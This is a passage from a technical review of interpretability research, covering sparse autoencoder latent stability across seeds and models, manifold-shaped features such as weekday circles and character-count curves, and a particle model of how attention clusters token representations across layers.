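| C′ | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |

The highest cosine is 0.67, so at the usual threshold none of the three directions returns. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and we can write each old direction exactly in terms of the new ones:

A = ⅔A′ − ⅓B′ + ⅔C′

The threshold makes the failure look more abrupt than it is. If the rotation were 55 degrees, each new direction would have a cosine of 0.72 with an old one, so all three would count as matches.

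If most activations lie along A, B or C, the original set is clearly better for an SAE, because it describes each of those activations with a single latent. If the activations are spread evenly around the diagonal, both sets do equally well, and which one the SAE learns depends on the random seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that something similar happens in GPT-2. Using samples of equal size, they estimated how many dimensions each group of dictionary entries effectively fills. Unstable entries filled 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for stable ones. The main axes of the unstable entries in one dictionary also described the unstable entries in other dictionaries well.

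This is evidence that the disagreement has a regular structure, but the shared region is large, with roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. Even an arbitrary 450-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 59 per cent of a random direction's squared length.

The mechanism is clearer in an experiment on artificial data, where Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Of these, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. The other 20 returned only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar subspaces for them. The researchers could partly recover these 20 from what the SAEs failed to reconstruct, but they had to know beforehand how many there were. So a latent that doesn't return may belong to a region where discrete features exist but SAEs can't single them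 out, or to a region without preferred directions. The researchers do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

### Making dictionaries agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, think that the pessimism about seeds is premature. They measure agreement by the average cosine between one-to-one partners, and report 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. (This is not the share of latents that match. If 80 per cent of the latents were identical and the rest perpendicular to their partners, the average would also be 0.80.)

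They also offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most k dictionary entries, and that different combinations never give the same sum. Then, for a suitable set of examples, any two such dictionaries that rebuild them all perfectly must be identical except for the order and scale of their entries. The theorem's set contains

k · C(n, k)²

examples, where n is the number of latents and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. With the 16,384 latents and k = 64 of the GPT-2 experiment, this number has more than 360 digits. Real SAEs may need far fewer examples, as Song and colleagues' own toy experiment did, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will agree.

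In that experiment, which had 16 true features, TopK dictionaries reached an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for standard ReLU dictionaries. The ranking was reversed on real activations from GPT-2, where Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the latents in a ReLU SAE were stable, compared with 52 per cent for TopK at similar sparsity. However, the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83 per cent instead of 89).

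Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond SAEs* that how well dictionaries recover the true features depends strongly on how many there are. In artificial activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features, TopK dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true features when there were 3,072 true features, but only 0.18 when there were 12,288. We therefore can't infer much about a large model from success on a small artificial problem.

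Choi and colleagues address this by dropping the encoder. For each activation, their method searches for the best sparse set of strengths, then recalculates them without the sparsity penalty to undo the shrinkage it causes. The method also penalises entries that are active together and point in similar directions. On artificial data, it recovered nearly all the true features in all 16 settings. On four small vision and language models, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M, the average cosine between runs was 0.84, which was 17.6 per cent higher than the average of six SAE designs but only 1.9 per cent higher than the best of them. Agreement between latents' strengths improved more, by 13.3 per cent over the best design.

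*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, by Jedryszek and Crook (2026), tests a simpler change, a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M, the share of working latents that met the strict rule across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But about 90 per cent of the latents died. With 40 latents active at a time, the number still working fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't train a small dictionary without the penalty to check.

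### More data

Independent runs may also find different features because they were trained on too little data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

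| Activations | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

"Same partner" means that the encoder vector and the dictionary entry were matched to the same latent in the reference, however weak the similarity. Reconstruction was often close to the reference by 25 million activations, long before the individual latents were.

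A shared partner alone is weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature. In one pair with low similarity, the latent from the smaller run responded to the word "average" and its partner to mathematical formatting. Two of the study's three example pairs also have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had the same starting point. If they did, the study's figures may overstate how well runs from different seeds would agree.

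The rise in overlap with more data is encouraging for the object view, but it doesn't show where the trend ends. The experiment compares different amounts of data, so it doesn't measure how much the features from two runs with 500 million activations and different seeds would overlap. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that full and reduced training will converge on the same features under certain conditions, but one condition is that the best solution is unique, which is the point in dispute.

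### When is agreement evidence of discovery?

Training runs with the same seed, data and data order produce the same dictionary every time, so their agreement is not evidence that they have discovered anything. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect this explains some of the agreement other researchers had found between adjacent layers.

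Constraints can have a similar effect. Principal component analysis describes a dataset with perpendicular axes, ordered by how much variance each one captures. Except for ties and the choice of sign, every run gives the same axes, but this follows from the method's definition and would happen even if the data had no natural parts. *Aligned Training* (2026) makes SAEs more consistent by fixing the dot product of each latent's encoder vector and dictionary entry at 1, and attributes the improvement to a smaller set of possible solutions. Greater consistency helps researchers who want to reuse labels, but a smaller set of solutions is not necessarily more accurate.

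Choi and colleagues' ablation shows that agreement between runs can mislead, because a more redundant dictionary can score higher. On the vision model CLIP, their method without the penalty on similar entries reached an average cosine of 0.85 between runs, but 5,564 of the 12,288 entries were duplicates. Adding the penalty removed all but one duplicate and lowered the average to 0.78.

Agreement is better evidence when it correlates with something the constraint doesn't guarantee. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more between seeds tended to be closer to the true features (correlation 0.90). When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable group of latents collapsed, so the SAE's design alone doesn't explain why latents are stable in the trained model.

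The evidence is less favourable when we compare different methods, which we would also expect to agree if they were all finding the same units. In CLIP, a ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while Choi and colleagues' method had five related latents, for things such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Their method also had one latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary and six in a larger one, for fur, tails, muzzles and other details. Finding much the same features from every seed therefore doesn't establish that they are indivisible, since a method can do this and still divide them differently when the dictionary grows.

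### Do different models share features?

Separately trained models have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't compare the directions of their latents. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents that were active on the same tokens, then asked whether the latents in one model were arranged similarly to their partners in the other. For example, if three latents formed a right triangle in one model, a matching arrangement would have their partners form one too, whatever its orientation.

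In model pairs such as Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the latents' arrangements were much more similar than under random pairings. But the researchers had discarded latent pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, and kept only those that shared a keyword among the tokens that activated them most strongly. The result shows that models arrange these selected latents in similar ways, but it doesn't show that their full dictionaries correspond.

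More recently, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single dictionary for four base models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and directions, but each latent is meant to be the same feature in all four. The shared dictionary explained 80 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 83 per cent for separate SAEs.

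Training itself causes some of this agreement, because it rewards a latent for reconstructing the other models' activations too, and the models choose the active latents jointly half the time. Ognev and colleagues therefore tested each model choosing alone. On average, all four models shared about 59 of the 128 latents each selected for a piece of text. For a typical latent, the correlation between its strengths in two models was 0.785, 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched afterwards.

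They also trained the dictionary without each of the four models in turn, froze it, and then attached the missing model. Reconstruction reached 98 per cent of what a separate SAE achieved. This is stronger evidence, since the new model had no influence on the dictionary, but its encoder still learned to activate the latents that the other models had activated. In Kim, Mun and Han's *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), a shared SAE transferred from four models to OLMo without retraining. Among 590 candidate latents, the typical overlap between two models' lists of strongest inputs was 0.569, measured as the inputs on both lists divided by the inputs on either. For two lists of 100, that is about 73 in common.

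The models in these studies processed the same text, and randomised networks can also yield latents for particular words, so shared latents for words are weak evidence of shared learned features. A few shared latents respond to more than particular words. Ognev and colleagues searched for 13 kinds of concept reported in earlier work, and required a latent to respond correctly in all four models. Most candidates failed, but one that passed responded to evaluative language in both languages they tested.

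The latents' effects agreed less between models than their meanings did. Scores for how clearly a description fitted a latent correlated at about 0.9 between models, while scores for the latent's effect on the output correlated at 0.48. Steering with the same latent often pushed different models towards the same concept, but Ognev and colleagues conclude that how each model computes with the latent is partly specific to that model. In terms of the causal test, two models can share a feature's content but use it differently.

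## Are features separate directions or parts of continuous shapes?

Most attempts to match features between runs and models assume that each feature has a single direction, which doesn't suit every property. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, and seven points on a straight line can't keep every day next to both of its neighbors. A model might represent the days on a manifold, a smooth curve or surface along which a property varies continuously. Several latents could then be parts of one feature, and we would have to decide whether to count the parts or the whole shape.

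### Circles for weekdays and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs more than one dimension. A feature is reducible if we can shift and rotate its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions. The first is that the parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as latitude and longitude might be. The second is that the feature is a mixture, in which some inputs vary only along a while b stays at zero, and the other inputs don't overlap with them. This happens if each breed of dog has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A feature is irreducible if no shift and rotation splits it in either way.

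A circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other. If a point on a circle of radius one has a horizontal coordinate of 0.6, its vertical coordinate must be 0.8 or −0.8, and rotating the axes doesn't remove the dependence. A circle isn't a mixture either, since no straight line meets it at more than two points. Real activations rarely satisfy these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each candidate came.

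They found candidates by grouping SAE entries that point in similar directions. In GPT-2, the activations that one group reconstructed formed a circle with the weekdays in order. Other groups formed circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

To test whether models use these circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly and Llama 29. They then fitted a plane in which the days lay on a circle, moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's position, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The plane therefore carries most of what later layers need to identify the day. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered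 only 8 prompts correctly, so having the circle isn't enough to do the calculation.

### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) describes a curve whose use is better understood. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In one prompt with a limit of 50 characters, the line had reached 42 and the next word was "aluminum", so the model started a new line.

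The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe after layer 1 still predicts the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model has a single "count" direction. Ten latents cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and at most counts two of them are active. Moving an activation to the position for a different count within the six dimensions changed the model's prediction of a line break to suit the new count.

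The curve is a compromise. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either very long vectors or gaps too small to survive noise, while a separate perpendicular direction for each count would take up 150 dimensions. A curve also lets attention heads compare two quantities, which we can see in a simplified version with a circle. Suppose that a count of i lies at the angle ωi, and that each line break stores the width k of the line it ends at the angle ωk. If a head rotates one of these by a fixed angle ωs before taking the dot product, the score is

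cos(ω(k − i − s))

This score peaks when s characters remain, whatever the line width. With only one dimension, the score would be proportional to i times k, so it would keep growing along the line instead of peaking near the end.

The real curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that align them in this way. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The head's query and key matrices raise this to nearly 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends to the earlier line break, which signals that the end of the line is near. One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets.

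Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The latents helped them find the mechanism. Their first attempts, with probes and patching alone, made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. But once they knew about the curve, they could describe the comparison as one rotation instead of a long list of interactions between latents. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also reports latents in open models that respond most strongly at one position and less on either side, and notes that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

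### How many features are in a circle?

Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and a dictionary has seven entries of length one, spaced evenly around the same circle. Neighbouring entries are 51 degrees apart, and a point midway between two of them has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with each. We can rebuild the point exactly by adding those two entries, each at a strength of 0.55. We could also rebuild it exactly using a dictionary with three evenly spaced entries, or one with 24.

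| Entries | Degrees between neighbours | Cosine between neighbours | Cosine of midpoint with nearest entries | Total strength needed at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 12 | 30 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 15 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

All four dictionaries can rebuild every point on the circle with at most two active latents. Larger dictionaries need slightly less total strength, so the sparsity penalty favours them, but nothing about the circle itself implies that it contains 24 features instead of seven. At the usual match threshold of 0.7, neighbouring latents count as different features in the dictionary with seven latents but as the same feature in the one with 12.

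The number is less arbitrary if the activations cluster at seven points, because a dictionary with one entry at each point is clearly best. So we need to know whether the model uses the positions between those points.

### How SAEs cover manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the linear representation hypothesis to curved shapes. They treat an activation as a sum of points,

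h ≈ m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

where each m lies on a different manifold and only a few manifolds contribute to any one activation. An ordinary feature is the special case in which the manifold is a straight ray.

Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one property, such as an age, a temperature or a colour. At layer 19, the activations formed curves or surfaces on which similar values were close together. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for one value to that for another, the output probabilities changed smoothly, for example when the model was naming colours from their numerical codes. They conclude that such curves and surfaces, called manifolds, are ubiquitous in language models. But they chose properties that vary continuously and held most other things fixed, so we can't tell from these examples what share of a model's features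 are manifolds.

An SAE could capture a manifold compactly, with one small group of latents that are active for every point on it, or tile it, with different latents for different parts. The researchers trained five SAE designs on Llama and selected the latents that best reconstructed each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving long after they had used as many latents as the manifold had dimensions, so none of the designs captured the manifolds compactly. They call this result dilution, in which many overlapping latents together represent the manifold. On the manifold of calendar years, for example, some latents fired on years with a particular final digit, and others tracked the decade.

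To find out which latents belong together, they used an Ising model from physics. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to fire together, and negative if one tends to be off when the other is on, as with latents for opposite sides of a circle. Grouping latents with strong couplings of either sign recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. It also revealed one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping by similar directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked less well, although this comparison used only three latents from each of three manifolds.

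Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved geometry explains why steering with single latents is often unreliable. In the circle with seven entries, if a point starts at one entry, adding a neighbouring entry at full strength moves it halfway round towards the neighbour, but also out to 1.8 times the radius. The result may be far from any activation the model normally produces. This explanation is plausible for weekdays or temperatures, but it doesn't apply to features that are single directions.

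### Regions instead of directions

Another approach gives up the search for directions that apply throughout the activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the space into overlapping regions, each with its own centre and its own directions of variation. An activation in region k is approximately

h ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the centre, the ten columns of Wₖ are the local directions, and z gives the activation's coordinates along them. Rotating the ten directions leaves the fit unchanged, so only the subspace they span has a definite meaning, and the individual directions do not.

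The researchers fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions to activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One region in Llama covered film and book genres, with local directions for fantasy, television and detective stories. A narrower region covered the word "National", and its local directions separated sports leagues from government committees. To test whether the parts have a causal role, they used a benchmark in which a method must isolate a property and edit it to change the model's answer. For both methods, a trained mask selected which components to edit.

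| Property (accuracy, %) | Gemma: SAE | Gemma: regions | Llama: SAE | Llama: regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 81.6 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 70.5 |

The regions did better in every case, but the researchers fitted them to the benchmark's training examples and took the SAE scores from earlier work, which may explain some of the gap. In Gemma, the centres alone did as well as the full method on the three geographical properties. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 80 to 39 per cent without the local directions, so the model seems to use both kinds of information. Moving activations towards a region's centre also steered the models better than adding SAE latents in most settings, though not as well as prompting.

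Shafran and colleagues report that 96 per cent of a typical decomposition into regions was interpretable, compared with 29 per cent for SAEs. The comparison is less informative because the two methods were judged differently. Their method describes an activation with two parts, a centre and an offset, and people judged the offset by whether similar activations shared a theme. For SAEs, a language model judged whether each active latent's existing label fitted the context, so a poor label could make an interpretable latent look uninterpretable.

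We can't count features by counting regions either, because researchers choose the number of regions before training. Some themes also covered several neighbouring regions. Emotions, for instance, had regions for happiness and surprise. In a sample of 670 regions, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

### Abrupt changes in a 3D model

If models store continuous properties as continuous shapes, small movements along those shapes should usually have gradual effects. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found less gradual changes in Dora-VAE, a model that compresses 3D objects into lists of vectors and then reconstructs them. They trained an SAE with 512 latents on these vectors. Many latents marked positions, but each was active only in certain stripes along an axis, instead of growing stronger from one end to the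 other.

The researchers then removed latents in steps of 5 per cent across 848,000 tests. Typically, the reconstruction error barely rose at first, then jumped, then levelled off. The jump was sharper for latents with a larger effect. When the researchers gradually removed one position latent, parts of objects disappeared and reappeared elsewhere without passing through the space between. Miao and colleagues conclude that the model's features are close to discrete states.

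The stripes are weak evidence for this, because an SAE can divide a continuous position into pieces just as it can divide a circle. Larger dictionaries were also less similar between runs, with average similarity falling from 0.42 with 256 latents to 0.21 with 1,024. Miao and colleagues suspect that there are many ways to tile the same space. The jumps are better evidence, since they depend on how the rest of the model responds. But the model's output specifies which points in space are occupied, and a threshold at that stage could turn a gradual internal change into a sudden change in the output.

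Dora-VAE uses attention layers, so the result has some relevance to transformers. But unlike an ordinary language model, it learns to reconstruct shapes and adds random noise to its compressed vectors. Miao and colleagues want to repeat the tests on text and images before generalising.

### Seven weekdays or a continuous week?

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B and moved activations along it at a constant rate. When they did this at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The later layers were least sensitive to small changes in seven regions that extended outwards from the centre of the circle like spokes, one through each day.

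The same movement at layer 28, near the output, had a smoother effect. Smooth steering in late layers may therefore reflect how a model converts activations into probabilities, so it doesn't establish that the model represents times between Monday and Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues steered at layer 19 of 32, so the same conversion might explain some of their weekday result.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that fall between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues saw the same shifts in Llama, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", had effects of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed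 the model's predicted hour by about a minute at most, while an equally large move along a separate time-of-day direction changed it by one to two hours.

Uncertain wording didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation inwards along one day's spoke, not round towards the other day. In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifted the activations for all seven days in the same way. Subtracting these shifts left seven clusters.

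For weekdays, the evidence now favours seven separate states arranged in a circle. This weakens the claim that the circle is irreducible, since a line through two of seven isolated points contains two sevenths of them. Models may not use the circle for arithmetic, either. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama used base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

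Weekdays already come in seven distinct kinds, so other properties may behave differently. Gupta and colleagues haven't tested colours, and they acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a natural state. Character counts are a better candidate for a continuous feature. They are also whole numbers, but probes for them are typically off by about five characters, so the representation has no sharp boundary between 42 and 43. The attention heads also depend on the order and spacing of the counts along the whole curve.

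### Is a manifold an object?

Bhalla and colleagues propose treating geometric shapes as the basic units of interpretability. This would preserve a version of the object view in which the character-count curve is one feature and the ten latents are a convenient way to describe positions on it. The number of features would no longer depend on how finely a dictionary covers each curve. There is some evidence that shapes are easier to find again than individual directions. At layer 6 of Mistral, interventions still worked with the weekday plane that Engels and colleagues derived from an SAE at layer 8, but had almost no effect with a plane from a probe trained at layer 8.

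But manifolds have uncertain boundaries too. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variance in the character-count curve, and a stricter cut-off could add more. In Llama, colours form a curved surface with a circle for hue and another dimension for lightness. If all our examples had the same lightness, we would find only the circle and might take it for the whole feature.

The definition of an irreducible feature doesn't remove this problem, because its results depend on the text researchers use. Latitude and longitude may vary independently in a sample of places from around the world, which makes them two features. In a sample of towns along a curved coastline, each coordinate constrains the other however we rotate the axes, so the same representation would count as one feature. Engels and colleagues note that their definition is purely statistical and involves no interventions. If later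 layers use latitude without regard to longitude, that is a good reason to count two features in both samples.

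## What happens to a token's representation from layer to layer?

When researchers moved an activation steadily around the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B, the output changed abruptly at layer 2 and more smoothly at layer 28. So a description that fits a feature at one layer may not fit it at another. A feature meets the test of constancy only if it persists through the changes that each layer makes to the token's representation.

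### Reading a prediction early

To predict the next token, a model must move a token's representation away from the fixed entry it starts as. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" starts as the entry for "is" and must end up giving "Paris" a high score. The logit lens shows part of this change by taking the vector from an intermediate layer and scoring every token in the vocabulary as if that layer were the last. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that GPT-2's middle layers often gave a plausible prediction, which later layers refined.

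The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers use the same directions as the last one. Suppose the final layer represents "Paris" as (1, 0) and "Rome" as (0, 1), but layer 10 represents them the other way round and a later layer swaps them. At layer 10, the lens would decode "Rome" when the model was about to answer "Paris". The tuned lens (2023) learns a separate translation for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. In the example, it would learn the swap and decode "Paris" at both layers, so the content would stay the same while the direction representing it changed.

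A learned translation has the same weakness as a probe, since it may extract information that the model doesn't use at that stage. Both lenses also show only information relevant to predicting the next token. A vector could encode that a text is in French without much effect on what either lens shows.

### How features persist, appear and fade

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, we can follow a fixed direction v exactly. Its reading after layer ℓ is

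v · h(ℓ) = v · h(0) + v · a(1) + v · m(1) + … + v · a(ℓ) + v · m(ℓ)

Suppose the reading is 0 at first, the attention module in layer 5 adds 3, and nothing else writes along v until the MLP in layer 20 adds −3. The feature appears in layer 5, persists for 15 layers and then disappears. A feature can also fade without any layer removing it. If the whole vector has a length of 10 after layer 5, the reading is 0.3 of the length. If later layers increase the length to 30 by adding in other directions, the reading is still 3 but only 0.1 of the length. Since the model rescales the vector before each module, the next module receives the feature at a third of its earlier strength.

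This calculation requires a known direction. Researchers can follow features without choosing directions beforehand by matching dictionary entries between layers. The Gemma Scope collection has SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. If an entry for the stream after layer 12 closely matches one after layer 11, the feature probably persisted. If it matches only an entry for layer 12's MLP output, that MLP probably added it.

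A missing match is harder to interpret because even two SAEs for the same layer may share fewer than half of their latents. When a latent has no match in the next layer, the model may have dropped the feature, changed its direction or kept it in a form that the next SAE divides differently. A shared seed, as in Gemma Scope, may also inflate the number of matches.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

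These methods describe what happened in a particular model, but they don't explain why some structures should last longer than others. A mathematical model offers one possible reason. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens of a text as particles on the surface of a sphere. Depth plays the role of time, so the particles move as the text passes through the layers. (This is a separate matter from how representations change over a long conversation.)

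Each token representation x has length one, because the model rescales it after every step. In the simplest version, the query, key and value matrices change nothing, so attention depends only on how similar two tokens are. Token i gives token j the weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ · xₖ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens, including i itself. The number β sets how sharp attention is. At β = 0, every token gets the same weight. At a high β, nearly all the weight goes to the most similar tokens, and a token is always most similar to itself. The weighted average of the tokens is

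mᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ

and token i moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = mᵢ − (xᵢ · mᵢ)xᵢ

The subtraction removes the part of the average that points straight out of the sphere, so the token's representation moves along the surface towards the average. Attention therefore pulls representations together, most strongly when the tokens are already similar.

In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement of tokens eventually collapses to a single point, whatever the value of β. Other mathematicians proved this general version in work on synchronisation. The proofs use the sum of exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ) over all pairs of tokens, which never falls as the tokens move and is highest when they all coincide. Other resting arrangements exist, but they are unstable.

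A transformer that reached this point could no longer distinguish its tokens, because every position would have the same representation. Geshkovski and colleagues resolve the apparent paradox by distinguishing two timescales. In their simulations, tokens quickly gathered into a few clusters, which then merged much more slowly. The intermediate state is metastable, like diamond at room temperature, which is less stable than graphite but changes into it too slowly to matter.

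### How long two tokens stay apart

We can see how slow the merging is with only two tokens. If the cosine of the angle between them is γ, each gives the other the weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(β(1 − γ)))

and γ grows at the rate 2w(1 − γ²). This is the paper's general equation with the number of tokens set to two. At a right angle, γ is 0 and the rate is

2 / (1 + exp(β))

which is also the speed at which the angle closes, in radians per unit of time. The last column of the table gives the time the two tokens take to go from a right angle to 26 degrees apart, where their cosine is 0.9.

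| β | Weight on the other token | Closing speed at a right angle | Time to reach 26 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.036 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 0.012% | 0.00025 | about 460 |

If we treat each layer as one unit of time, a hundred layers at β = 9 would bring the tokens less than two degrees closer together. How fast tokens approach each other also depends on the angle between them. At β = 4, tokens 120 degrees apart move together at about an eighth of the speed of tokens 90 degrees apart.

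The same figures apply to two equal clusters of any size, because extra tokens increase the attraction within and between clusters in the same proportion. They don't apply to many scattered tokens. With 1,000 tokens all at right angles to one another and β = 9, each token gives 11 per cent of its attention weight to the other 999 combined, and these all pull it towards the same centre. According to the paper's equation, all 1,000 tokens are within 26 degrees of one another after about 22 units of time, which is within the depth of many real models. So sharp attention can keep established clusters apart for longer than any realistic depth, but the same β may not keep many separate tokens apart.

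Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, and Geshkovski and colleagues prove that tokens which start in such directions follow almost the same course. Several lasting clusters therefore might not form in a real model, which has thousands of dimensions. The clearest simulations of such clusters use a circle, though the paper also reports intermediate clusters in 128 dimensions with random query, key and value matrices.

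### Why clusters last and where they come from

A year later, Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that clusters can last for a very long time. They assume that n tokens start in compact, well-separated groups. Let ε measure how wide each group is, and let α be the highest cosine between tokens in different groups, allowing each group to spread to about twice its initial size by this measure. The tokens then stay in their groups for a time of at least

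(ε/n) exp((1 − α)β)

If the smallest angle between the groups is 90 degrees, raising β by 5 multiplies this guaranteed time by about 150. Within each group, the tokens become almost identical.

The theorem requires quite sharp attention. With ε = 0.05 and groups at right angles, β has to be above about 12 for five tokens and above about 29 for 1,000. But clusters can last under weaker conditions. In a simulation of five tokens on a circle with β = 4, the tokens formed two clusters by about time 9, which stayed in place until about time 356. The clusters then approached each other and merged quickly. With more clusters, we would expect several such mergers, separated by long periods of little change.

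The proof assumes that the groups are already separated. In *Emergence of Meta-Stable Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024) examine how groups can form from many tokens spread almost evenly around a circle. We can describe the slight irregularities in the starting positions as a sum of waves with different numbers of peaks. Attraction amplifies some waves faster than others, and the fastest-growing wave comes to dominate. In their simulations, each of its peaks became a cluster. The number of peaks grows roughly with the square root of β, so quadrupling β roughly doubles the number of clusters. The number of clusters therefore depends on how sharp attention is, as well as on the text.

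### Causal masking

Language models that generate text use causal masking, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, add this rule to the particle model. If the value matrix is the identity, the first token never moves, because it can attend only to itself. They prove that the other tokens then converge to its position from almost every starting arrangement, whatever the query and key matrices are.

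But this collapse is also slow. When Karagodin and colleagues simulated 200 tokens on a circle with β = 64, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and barely moved until at least time 500. Many of the clusters formed around tokens that had started far from every earlier token. Such a token is only weakly attracted to the earlier ones, so it stays almost still while later tokens gather around it. Karagodin and colleagues prove that these tokens remain nearly fixed for a long time, and that if they were completely fixed, every other token would end up close to one of them. They have not proved that the other tokens finish gathering before the centres move.

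A token's role therefore depends on the tokens before it. The same word could start a cluster in one text and join an existing cluster in another, where an earlier token was already close to it.

Value matrices that do change the tokens can lead to other outcomes. Karagodin and colleagues expect tokens to gather at two opposite points if the matrix stretches one direction more than all the others. If the matrix's largest eigenvalue (the factor by which it stretches its dominant direction) is negative, tokens repel one another and spread into clouds. Some attention heads in ALBERT, a trained language model, have value matrices of this kind.

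### Three phases

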